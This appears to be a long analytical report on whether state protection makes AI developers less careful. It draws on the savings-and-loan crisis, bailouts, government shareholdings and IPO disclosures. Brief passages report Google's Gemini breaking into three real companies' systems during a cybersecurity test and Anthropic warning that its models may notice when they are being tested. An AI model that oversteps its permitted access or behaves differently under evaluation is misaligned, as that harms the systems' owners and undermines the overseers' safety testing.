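American savings institutions of the 1980s are the clearest case of forbearance encouraging risk. They used deposits to fund long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. Between January 1980 and May 1981, the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills rose from about 6.5% to 16.3%, so the institutions had to pay depositors more while their old mortgages earned the same. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage at 8% that might have been worth only $80,000 at the new rates, while the institution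 still owed its depositors $100,000.

By the end of 1982, 415 savings institutions were insolvent, owing more than their assets were worth. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, by a later estimate, but the federal fund that insured their deposits had $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money and didn't want to alarm people by closing so many institutions at once. Many officials also thought the losses existed only on paper and would vanish when interest rates fell.

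Regulators therefore let the institutions keep operating. They cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 3%, and they let them spread certain losses over ten years and count the unrecognised part as an asset. Congress and several states let the institutions move into riskier lending just when supervision was weakest. In 1983 the regional office covering much of the Southwest moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and the number of examinations in the region fell by a third.

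Between 1982 and 1985 the savings and loan industry's assets grew by 56%, more than twice as fast as those of commercial and savings banks. Empire Savings, in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years, and failed in March 1984. Many institutions lent to property developers on terms that made the loans look profitable from the first day. A developer who wanted $1 million for two years might receive a loan of $1.28 million, and the institution would use the extra to pay itself the interest and fees, so losses appeared only when the building didn't sell.

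The savings and loan crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, including $132 billion from federal taxpayers. Forbearance accounts for only part of this, because some institutions were already insolvent when it began and a property slump in the Southwest added to the losses. Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*, reports an estimate that delay in closing 1,130 institutions added $66 billion. He also cites a study of 952 institutions that fell short of capital standards at the end of 1979 and were still open a year later. In that study, the delay in closing the 362 that eventually failed cost more than twice as much as dealing with all 952 in 1980 would have. The economists George Benston and Mike Carhill, however, concluded that forbearance had not been particularly costly, and some institutions did recover when interest rates fell.

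Forbearance did less damage where supervisors kept control. Mutual savings banks, which the FDIC insured, had much the same problem with old mortgages as savings and loans did. The FDIC had the money to close the failing ones, and it gave others extra time while restricting their growth. Mutual savings bank failures cost far less than those of savings and loans. The FDIC is judging its own record, but a national commission on the crisis also credited the limits on growth. This suggests that officials could give an AI developer more time to meet a safety standard without much danger, if they stopped it from releasing more powerful models in the meantime.

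### Gambling for resurrection

Suppose an institution's assets are worth exactly what it owes, so its owners get nothing if it closes. Instead of closing it, they can make a bet with a 20% chance of gaining $100 million and an 80% chance of losing $50 million. If the bet succeeds, the owners keep the $100 million. If it fails, they still have nothing, and the deposit insurer covers the $50 million loss. On average, the owners gain $20 million and the insurer loses $40 million, so the bet loses $20 million overall.

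Economists call this gambling for resurrection. In this example, owners with $50 million of their own money in the institution would bear the whole loss and refuse the bet, but they would accept it if they had less than $25 million at stake. Thomson writes that the operators of savings institutions made a "desperate gamble to regain solvency", often with investments that had little chance of paying off.

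Forbearance allowed the institutions to stay open and gamble, but they also needed funding, which depositors provided because the government had insured them. The case is therefore evidence about leniency combined with a guarantee, and can't show what leniency would have done alone.

A developer short of money could face a similar choice over a release. Suppose a start-up will run out of cash in three months, would be worth nothing in a bankruptcy, and has just found a flaw in its new model that would take three months to fix. If it waits, its investors leave and the owners get nothing. If it releases the model now, there is a 60% chance that the launch attracts new funding and leaves the owners with a stake worth $20 billion, a 35% chance that the model flops, and a 5% chance that it causes an accident that does $300 billion of damage. On average, releasing gains the owners $12 billion and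 costs the potential victims $15 billion. A developer with $200 billion to lose would have an expected loss of $10 billion from the same 5% chance, and would wait unless releasing early were worth more than that.

Rescue and leniency could have opposite effects on this start-up. If the government lent it enough to survive three months, and the owners then had a 65% chance of the same $20 billion stake, waiting would be worth $13 billion and they would fix the flaw. If officials declined to block the release because blocking it would bankrupt the company, the owners would release without fixing the flaw. Regulators without the money to close savings institutions were in a similar position to those officials, since only leniency let them avoid dealing with a failure.

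The comparison with savings institutions is also weaker because a struggling start-up has no insured depositors, so its investors can refuse to fund the gamble. They might still fund it, since shareholders would collect most of the winnings. Companies in trouble don't always gamble, and the financially weak ones in Gormley and Matsa's study tended to diversify. Trout thinks gambling is plausible when a whole industry is short of money, because leading companies might bet everything on a risky new product to eliminate their rivals.

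The largest AI start-ups do not look desperate, judging by revenue figures reported in late 2026. But OpenAI planned to spend an average of $120 billion a year on infrastructure until 2030, according to the Open Markets Institute, far more than it was earning. A company with such a plan depends on investors staying confident and could run short of money suddenly.

A firm that gambles to survive can also make its competitors less careful. Insolvent savings institutions offered high interest to attract deposits, and by 1987 solvent institutions in Texas had to pay about half a percentage point more than those elsewhere. Commercial banks started to copy the insolvent institutions' lax lending to keep customers. A start-up that skipped testing to survive could likewise push well-funded rivals to release sooner, even if those rivals expected no leniency.

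### Bailouts in disguise

A government that refuses a company an overt bailout, such as a loan guarantee, can still protect it with what Block calls covert bailouts, such as tax breaks, trade barriers or relief from regulation. Voters may never recognise these as help.

Covert help can be aimed at a single company. In 1983 the Reagan administration raised tariffs and imposed quotas on imported motorcycles with engines over 700 cubic centimetres. The proclamation named no company, but Harley-Davidson was the only American manufacturer of such engines. Even overt help can be disguised as a general policy. A 1971 law offered loan guarantees to any company that met its conditions, but it expired after two years and limited the guarantees to $250 million in total, exactly what the aircraft maker Lockheed wanted. Lockheed was the only company that ever received one.

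In *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, written after the 2008 financial crisis, Block argued that indirect bailouts would probably continue even if Congress eliminated overt ones. A developer could therefore believe a government's promise never to give it money and still expect leniency, which costs the budget nothing and needs no vote.

Failing to enforce a testing rule against a thriving developer is not a bailout in her sense, because the company isn't in distress. But it could easily be more dangerous than helping a failing developer, since a thriving one probably has more powerful models to release.

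Limits on liability fall between rescue and forbearance. Block calls the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents, a prospective bailout, meaning that Congress arranged the help before anyone needed it. In 1957 the Act required nuclear operators to buy $60 million of private insurance, the most available at the time. The government promised up to $500 million more, and victims would have borne any damage beyond $560 million. The $500 million resembled a rescue because taxpayers would have paid it, while the cap was forbearance. Congress later replaced the public money with payments from all nuclear operators after an accident, but it kept a cap. Trout attributes the switch to operator payments to concern about charity hazard.

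Like a rescue, a liability cap takes effect only after a disaster, but it leaves shareholders with their investment. It is also easier to rely on, because it is already law. In the earlier example, a cap certain to halve the developer's loss would be worth $0.5 billion a year. If the developer thought a rescue that would save as much had a one-in-five chance of happening, that rescue would be worth $0.1 billion a year.

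Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a US think tank, suspects that AI companies want protection of this kind. In a RedState opinion piece, he suggests they might accept federal safety standards in return for limits on damages. He points to US laws that shield vaccine makers from many injury claims and compensate patients through federal programmes. He admits there is "scant evidence" of any such plan for AI. The effect of such a deal on safety would depend on the standards, and strict ones could make developers more careful.

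### Leniency now and harsher rules later

One objection is that leniency may not last, because a disaster could lead to far stricter rules than the ones the government declined to enforce.

This did happen to the savings institutions. In 1989 Congress abolished both their regulator and their insurer, and began to phase out an accounting concession that regulators had encouraged them to use. The phase-out soon pushed a number of them into or close to insolvency. Many sued, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled for three of them. Further rules that took effect in December 1992 gave regulators much less freedom to leave weak institutions alone.

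But the prospect of harsher rules evidently hadn't restrained the gamblers. Some owners had already taken out their money as dividends and high salaries, and the new rules also fell on healthy institutions that had never gambled. An AI developer might reason the same way. If leniency is worth $1.2 billion a year and a backlash would cost the company $20 billion, exploiting the leniency is profitable unless doing so raises the yearly chance of a backlash by more than 6 percentage points. One company's carelessness is unlikely to raise it that much, particularly if a rival's accident could bring the same rules. The objection is much stronger if a backlash would destroy the whole $200 billion company, because the threshold then falls to 0.6 points.

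A developer might also doubt that strict rules would stay strict. When Thomson wrote, less than four years after Congress had begun paying for the savings crisis, some current and former regulators were again recommending forbearance for troubled banks.

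## What governments have led AI developers to expect

State protection can make a developer less careful only if somebody at the company expects it. Officials rarely say what they would do after an AI accident, so developers have to guess from how governments have treated AI companies so far. The White House has ruled out a bailout, but it has also taken shares in dozens of companies and helped a chipmaker's chief executive get his job back. It has asked AI developers to police themselves and has tried to exclude one of them from government work.

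### Refusals of a bailout

The White House's clearest refusal of federal support followed a remark by Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, records her suggestion in a November 2025 interview that the federal government might provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance their data-centre chips. Friar soon withdrew the remark, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point.

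A guarantee of this kind would have protected the lenders who paid for the chips. Loan guarantees usually pay out regardless of why the borrower defaulted, so this one might have covered a default after an accident. Any effect on safety would have come through those lenders, who may not have worried much about accidents even without a guarantee.

David Sacks responded by promising that there would be no federal bailout. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that other officials, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that the administration had no plans for a backstop and was not considering one. These officials were describing the administration's plans at a time when OpenAI was in no immediate danger. A developer that finds the time inconsistency argument convincing would learn little from their statements about what the government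 would do in the week after a disaster. The refusals probably still lowered expectations somewhat, because an administration that wanted companies to count on its help could have said nothing. Some members of Congress have also pledged to oppose a bailout.

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not reassured. In a November letter, she had asked Sacks and another White House official whether they planned to prop up AI companies, and her office says they never replied. In January 2026 she wrote to Sam Altman. Her letter listed OpenAI's requests for public support, including a March 2025 letter to the White House that called for tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure. In October the company had asked for an existing semiconductor tax credit to be extended to more of the AI supply chain. Warren thought OpenAI was laying the groundwork for government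 guarantees while its executives and shareholders kept the profits.

These requests show that OpenAI wanted public money to help build data centres, but they are poor evidence that it expected a rescue if its models hurt people. Tax credits make a company's future more valuable in ordinary times, so through the value effect they could make it more careful, provided it expected to lose them after an accident.

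### The state as a shareholder

The administration has been much more willing to buy shares than to promise bailouts. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* put the number of companies in which the government holds shares at 41 in December 2026. The figure comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the deals, and it overstates what the government already owns. Cato's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 22 of the 41 deals as only announced, 15 as closed and four as partly closed.

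Other counts differ because they cover different investments. Cato leaves out those made by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that has had express authority to buy shares since 2018. The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026) used a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that includes them, and reported 39 deals worth $27.7 billion. Mint's later *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals worth about $30 billion. The companies are mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing. In October 2026, the administration was still only talking about taking shares in frontier developers.

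The largest holding is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government took a stake of roughly 10% for $8.9 billion, $5.7 billion of which came from grants Congress had already funded under the CHIPS Act. According to Mint, the shares were later worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion.

According to court papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit, Intel's board papers recorded a Commerce Department lawyer warning the company's finance chief not to mistake talks over the deal for a negotiation (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). The finance chief also received advice that refusing would "have consequences" and that the board should consider the "benefits of having a friend in this administration", including help with customers.

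The papers are unusually direct evidence that a company weighed future government favour as part of a share deal. But Intel wasn't choosing freely, and the help it had in mind was ordinary and commercial. The published extracts don't discuss what the government would do if an Intel product caused a disaster.

Owning shares in a company gives the government its own reason to treat that company leniently. President Trump regularly boasts about the rise in Intel's share price, according to Primack. That gives him a motive to avoid decisions that would lower it. This motive would matter more for safety if the government owned part of a frontier developer.

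*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been talking to OpenAI's Altman for over a year about the government taking a stake in the company, and that OpenAI would donate the shares. These would go into a fund that paid ordinary Americans part of AI companies' profits. Trump said in June 2026 that "pieces could be given to the American public". He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible participants, although *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) described Anthropic as sitting the proposal out. According to Mint, news reports in July 2026 said Altman had in mind a 5% stake, with other leading AI companies contributing similar amounts.

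A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was reportedly seeking in September 2026. If officials blocked a release and the company's value fell by 10%, the fund would lose $7 billion on paper, and households expecting a dividend might blame the officials. But if an accident destroyed the company, the fund would lose the whole $70 billion. A shareholding therefore gives the government reason both to want careful testing and to avoid delays. The loss from a delay is certain and immediate, so politicians facing an election may well give it more weight than the risk of an accident.

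OpenAI would get no money for a donated stake, so the donation would not be a rescue. Its existing owners would be giving up $70 billion and might expect something in return. They might equally see the donation as a way to avoid something worse, since Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

In an interview with TIME, Trump again raised the idea of the US taking a stake in AI developers, saying "I might. Maybe I could do that". He also threatened penalties over rogue AI agents in the same interview (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A developer could reasonably take both remarks seriously or dismiss both.

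Some people expect state ownership to restrain AI companies. Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, who thinks the government's stakes in the AI supply chain could give leverage to a future president who wanted to regulate the industry seriously. If a company sold shares to a friendly administration, the government would still be a shareholder under a hostile one.

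A court or a new Congress could also unwind the government's equity stakes, so a developer should not rely too heavily on them for protection. The Cato Institute's *The Government's Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation* argues that none of the laws the administration cites expressly lets it buy shares in private American companies. Cato is campaigning against the deals, but it points out that Congress has granted this power explicitly when it wanted to, as in the 2008 bank rescues.

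### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

The most dramatic case of official help for one company's leader involved Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after reports of an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The board rejected his offer to return, then voted unanimously to take him back less than two weeks after he left.

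Trump had called publicly for Huang's reinstatement the day before. Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that he also dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) relays a New York Times account that Vice President JD Vance helped to obtain two assurances the board needed. The administration confirmed that it did not consider Huang a national security threat and that he was not facing criminal charges.

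Nvidia's chairman said that reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO was in the best interests of the company's stockholders, employees, partners and customers. Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31% that day. It is unclear from the share price alone whether investors were glad to have Huang back or had concluded that the White House would look after the company.

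In Dam and Koetter's study, German supervisors reduced moral hazard by acting against bank managers personally. Huang's case suggests that a US administration might instead protect a manager whose board had dismissed him. An AI executive who expected similar protection would have less reason to fear dismissal after an accident.

But this case is limited evidence of what AI developers can expect. Huang's troubles concerned his private life and national security, and no Nvidia product had killed or injured anyone. He has a close personal relationship with Trump, which few AI executives could count on. Nvidia also supplies almost the whole industry, while OpenAI and Anthropic have rivals that could take over many of their customers. However, Trump told CNBC that keeping Huang was essential to America's lead over China in AI, and he could say the same about the head of a leading AI company.

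The White House also did not end the investigations. The Securities and Exchange Commission was still examining whether Nvidia had misled investors, and the Justice Department had an open criminal investigation into a company called Megaspeed. Congressional committees were looking into the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reports that Trump told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls.

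A day later Trump said that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the company didn't need government aid, and Trump worried that a purchase might lead to accusations of insider trading, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Bessent treated a government stake as a form of aid, but Trump seems to see it more as an investment, so his buying shares in a company may reveal little about whether he would rescue it.

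### Signs that Washington will not restrain developers

Governments have more strongly encouraged developers to expect forbearance. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

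The accord is lenient compared with a law that carries penalties. It leaves companies most of their freedom, and a developer that breaks its promise risks embarrassment and the president's anger, but no fine. It still adds some restraint compared with having no agreement, because auditors might notice precautions that a company had quietly dropped.

The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Some of the industry's own leaders had just asked for a slower pace. If a president won't slow AI companies down when some of their leaders ask him to, the companies can reasonably doubt that he would do it against their wishes.

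The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI developers. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for up to ten years, but the Senate removed the plan from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress or the courts can override a state law, but the order may still lead developers to expect that a strict one would not survive. A lawsuit could also delay enforcement even if the state eventually won.

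Overriding state law would not always make developers less careful. If Congress replaced fifty sets of rules with a single strict one, developers could face more restraint than before. The worry is greatest if the federal government blocks state rules without replacing them.

In August 2025 Trump also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies.

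### Authorities that have not held back

Many officials who could restrain developers do not answer to the White House. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and fine companies that break them. An American developer could hope that US tariff threats would make the Commission hesitate, but that protection would depend on the outcome of a trade dispute.

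American states have also acted without waiting for the federal government. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it added further AI laws in September 2026. Illinois legislators have pursued their own bill, SB 315. State laws undermine any belief that developers will face no rules, but they don't necessarily cost developers enough to change a decision. The 2025 California law allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with what a developer could earn by releasing a model a few weeks early.

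On 30 September 2026, a day after the accord, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide investigation, which Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). A developer that had read the accord as a promise to leave the industry alone would have had reason to reconsider, though the investigation might still end without any penalty.

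The strongest federal action against a developer came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers to ensure compliance (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The department later lifted the restrictions and the models returned. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) treated the episode as a warning to investors that the government could shut the company down. The order also showed other developers that the federal government was able and willing to take a leading model off the market.

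### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk to national security. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply the models, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*.

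Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks hours after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use.

The courts have not settled whether the label was lawful. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

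The dispute suggests that a government's treatment of a developer can depend on political favour. Suppose two developers could each lose $200 billion in an accident. Each sees some chance that officials would spare it half the loss, and some chance that a backlash would double the loss.

| | Developer in favour | Developer out of favour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of escaping half the loss | 70% | 10% |
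| Chance of bearing the normal loss | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of a backlash that doubles the loss | 5% | 40% |
| Loss it expects to bear ($bn) | 140 | 270 |
| Probability of an accident it accepts | 0.71% | 0.37% |

In this example, the first developer would accept a 0.5% risk without any state involvement. The government makes that developer less careful and the second developer more careful than they would otherwise be. The second developer might therefore be the safer company even though the government treats it unfairly.

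This conclusion depends on the government punishing developers for accidents. The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused its terms, and a company can avoid that kind of punishment by agreeing to more military uses, which does nothing to improve its testing. If officials would punish a disfavoured developer whether or not it had an accident, the threat gives it no extra reason for care. The developer might even have less to lose from an accident, because government hostility makes its future less valuable.

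The government also penalised Anthropic in the dispute for keeping restrictions on its own products. Anthropic's rivals could conclude that they would win more favour by loosening limits than by defending them. That would give them a reason to take less care even if they did not expect a rescue or expect rules to go unenforced.

### What developers tell investors

A company's own documents are the best available evidence of what it believes. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, and about a third of the document covers risks. The company warned that an incident involving any frontier AI, even a rival's, could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It did not suggest that the government would help it after an accident.

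Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which could leave the company with "potentially significant uninsured losses", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Among political risks, Fortune also lists possible nationalisation, in which the state would take over the company. This could be as bad for shareholders as bankruptcy, but lenders and staff might do better than if the company closed.

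Taken literally, the prospectus describes a company that fears a backlash and expects to bear its own losses, which is the opposite of charity hazard. However, securities law punishes companies for hiding bad news, so prospectuses dwell on what could go wrong. A company that privately hoped for a rescue would have no duty to mention it, and good reason not to, given the reaction to Friar's remark. Anthropic was also in open conflict with the government when it wrote the prospectus, so its fears may not be typical.

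Credit ratings give a rough indication of whether outsiders expect a government to support a company. The ratings of Germany's Landesbanken, for example, fell after the banks lost their state guarantee. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, even though the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. If the rating agency had been sure that the government would support Anthropic, it would probably have rated the bonds higher.

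## Whether investors, partners and customers punish safety risk

The market might penalize a careless AI developer even if the state protected it. Investors could sell its shares, partners could withhold computing power, lenders could charge more interest, and customers could leave. This market discipline works only if someone can see that the risk has risen, would lose something in an accident, and has the power to penalize the developer before an accident happens. An uninsured depositor in a shaky bank meets all three conditions, but few of those who deal with AI developers do.

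### What outsiders can see

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing" (2026), but Sam Altman ruled out going public in 2026. Investors can therefore read Anthropic's prospectus but not OpenAI's.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, while SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, devoted 38. But long lists of risks are common in such filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some of Anthropic's admissions are unusual. It told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV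 Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In a September draft, it said that its models might notice when it was testing them, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

An investor who reads all this learns that the risk exists, but not how large it is or whether Anthropic is becoming more careful. Figures on safety spending would help. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* found none in the draft, although Anthropic said separately that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing power during a sample week in July. A figure for one week cannot show a trend, and being careful involves more than computing power.

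Investors may also learn about a problem months after the company does. Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies' systems during a test in May 2026. The testing company, Irregular, told Google at the end of July, but Google disclosed the breaches only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google said it had no need to disclose them because the model had done no harm and had stopped once it recognised its mistake. Investors could not have reacted to the breaches until they were disclosed.

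### What shareholders would lose

Limited liability makes shareholders tolerant of risk, but many of them also own shares in hundreds of other companies through index funds, and an AI accident could damage those companies too.

Suppose releasing a model early would raise a developer's value by 5% if all went well, but would carry a 1% chance of an accident that made its shares worthless. A founder has $1 million, all in the developer, while an index-fund investor has $1 million, with only $20,000 in the developer.

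| Investor | Average gain if an accident would sink only the developer | Average gain if it would also cut the rest of the market by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | $39,500 | $39,500 |
| Index-fund investor | $790 | −$1,170 |

The founder favours the early release in both cases. The index-fund investor opposes it if an accident would cut the value of his other shares by more than about 8%. A loss that large could easily happen, because the market depends heavily on AI. AI stocks accounted for nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

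Diversified investors are therefore the shareholders most likely to care about tail safety risk, but they own a small part of each company, so few of them would spend much time studying its testing. They also count only harm that lowers share prices, and an accident could kill thousands of people in a poor country without doing so. State support for the whole market would also weaken their objection to an early release, even if no developer were rescued. If the investor expected the authorities to limit the fall to 5%, perhaps by cutting interest rates, he would again favour the early release, with an average gain of $300.

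### How share prices and valuations moved

The clearest market reaction to the safety debate came on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and Altman agreed. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Nvidia fell more than 3% that morning, while three other chipmakers, Intel, AMD and Marvell, lost 5% to 6%. Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell about 1.6%. The S&P 500 closed down only 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

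Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell data centre equipment much more than the technology companies that buy it. The buyers could stop building, keep earning money from what they already had, and increase their cash flow. Max Kettner of HSBC similarly told Bloomberg, in *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026), that slower building could eventually make AI companies more profitable. If they are right, Alphabet's shareholders rewarded the prospect of lower spending, and their attitude to accidents hardly mattered.

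Still, the reaction suggests that investors don't always punish caution. They seemed comfortable with an industry-wide slowdown, at least for the largest companies. A developer that slowed down alone might fare worse. The analyst Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers could catch up, which would be another reason for Meta's shares to rise. Luria also doubted that the labs were slowing down, since none had announced a moratorium on training.

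Other news makes 14 September hard to interpret. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds reached 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week.

Economists use event studies to try to remove such influences. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, predict its return for the day, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 was down 0.64% at 9:45 that morning and put Alphabet's early gain at around 2%. If Alphabet usually moves by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%, it should have fallen by about 0.8%, so its unexplained gain was about 2.8%. A simple study would repeat this calculation for every incident and training pause disclosed between July and September, and compare the results with ordinary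 days. It could also test whether an incident at one developer most reduces the share prices of the listed companies with the largest stakes in it, as it should if investors were pricing safety.

Investors did not visibly punish Alphabet when the Gemini breaches became public on a Friday. Its shares were up 0.25% in after-hours trading. A German market report headed *Alphabet-Aktie steigt* ("Alphabet share rises") covered both the breaches and Google's fine of more than €400 million for misusing location data.

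But a rising share price is weak evidence that investors ignore safety. Suppose an incident leads investors to raise their estimate of the yearly chance of an accident costing the owner $200 billion from 0.5% to 1%. The extra expected loss is $1 billion a year, or about $20 billion today at a 5% interest rate. For an owner worth $4 trillion, that is a 0.5% fall in the share price. Managers would barely notice a fall that size amid ordinary daily trading, even if investors had priced the risk perfectly.

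OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so its fundraising is the best guide to investors' views. It cut the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after some investors resisted the higher price, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026). The lower figure was still almost 50% above its existing valuation of $852 billion, even though OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack and paused some of its training since agreeing that valuation. The reported reasons for the cut were the cost of AI infrastructure, a fall in technology shares, and fatigue among investors who had already put in a lot of money. Nothing in the report suggests that safety concerns affected the price, though some investors may have had them privately.

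Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite 93 pages of warnings. The company sold the shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. They closed at just over $97 on the first day, even though US indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' share options, compared with the $2 trillion discussed in early October. The wider fall in technology shares could explain the difference.

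Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" mattered to investors most immediately because it affected whether Anthropic could grow. Investors who think this way will worry about failures that delay a product or drive away customers. They have less reason to worry about a rare disaster that would probably come after they had sold their shares.

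### Owners who cannot outvote the founders

Shareholders who think a company is reckless can usually vote to replace its directors, but holders of Anthropic's ordinary shares cannot. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, elect four of the seven directors.

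This also protects the founders if they are more careful than investors would like. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested that this might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes an interview in which Altman said he was happy to be able to handle the safety work ahead "as a private company". He seems to have expected public shareholders to make that work harder.

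Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The voting structure makes this promise more believable than it would be at an ordinary company, where shareholders could dismiss a chief executive for delaying a lucrative model. But the same structure would also stop shareholders from dismissing the founders if they became reckless.

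Shareholders can still sell, but that matters only if Anthropic needs more money from investors. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a private share sale added about $105 billion. It owes $69.8 billion under purchase and lease commitments in the following year, so it could cover more than three years of payments at that rate before counting any revenue. But its commitments total about $895 billion, nearly four times its cash, so investors have little influence over Anthropic now but may have much more later.

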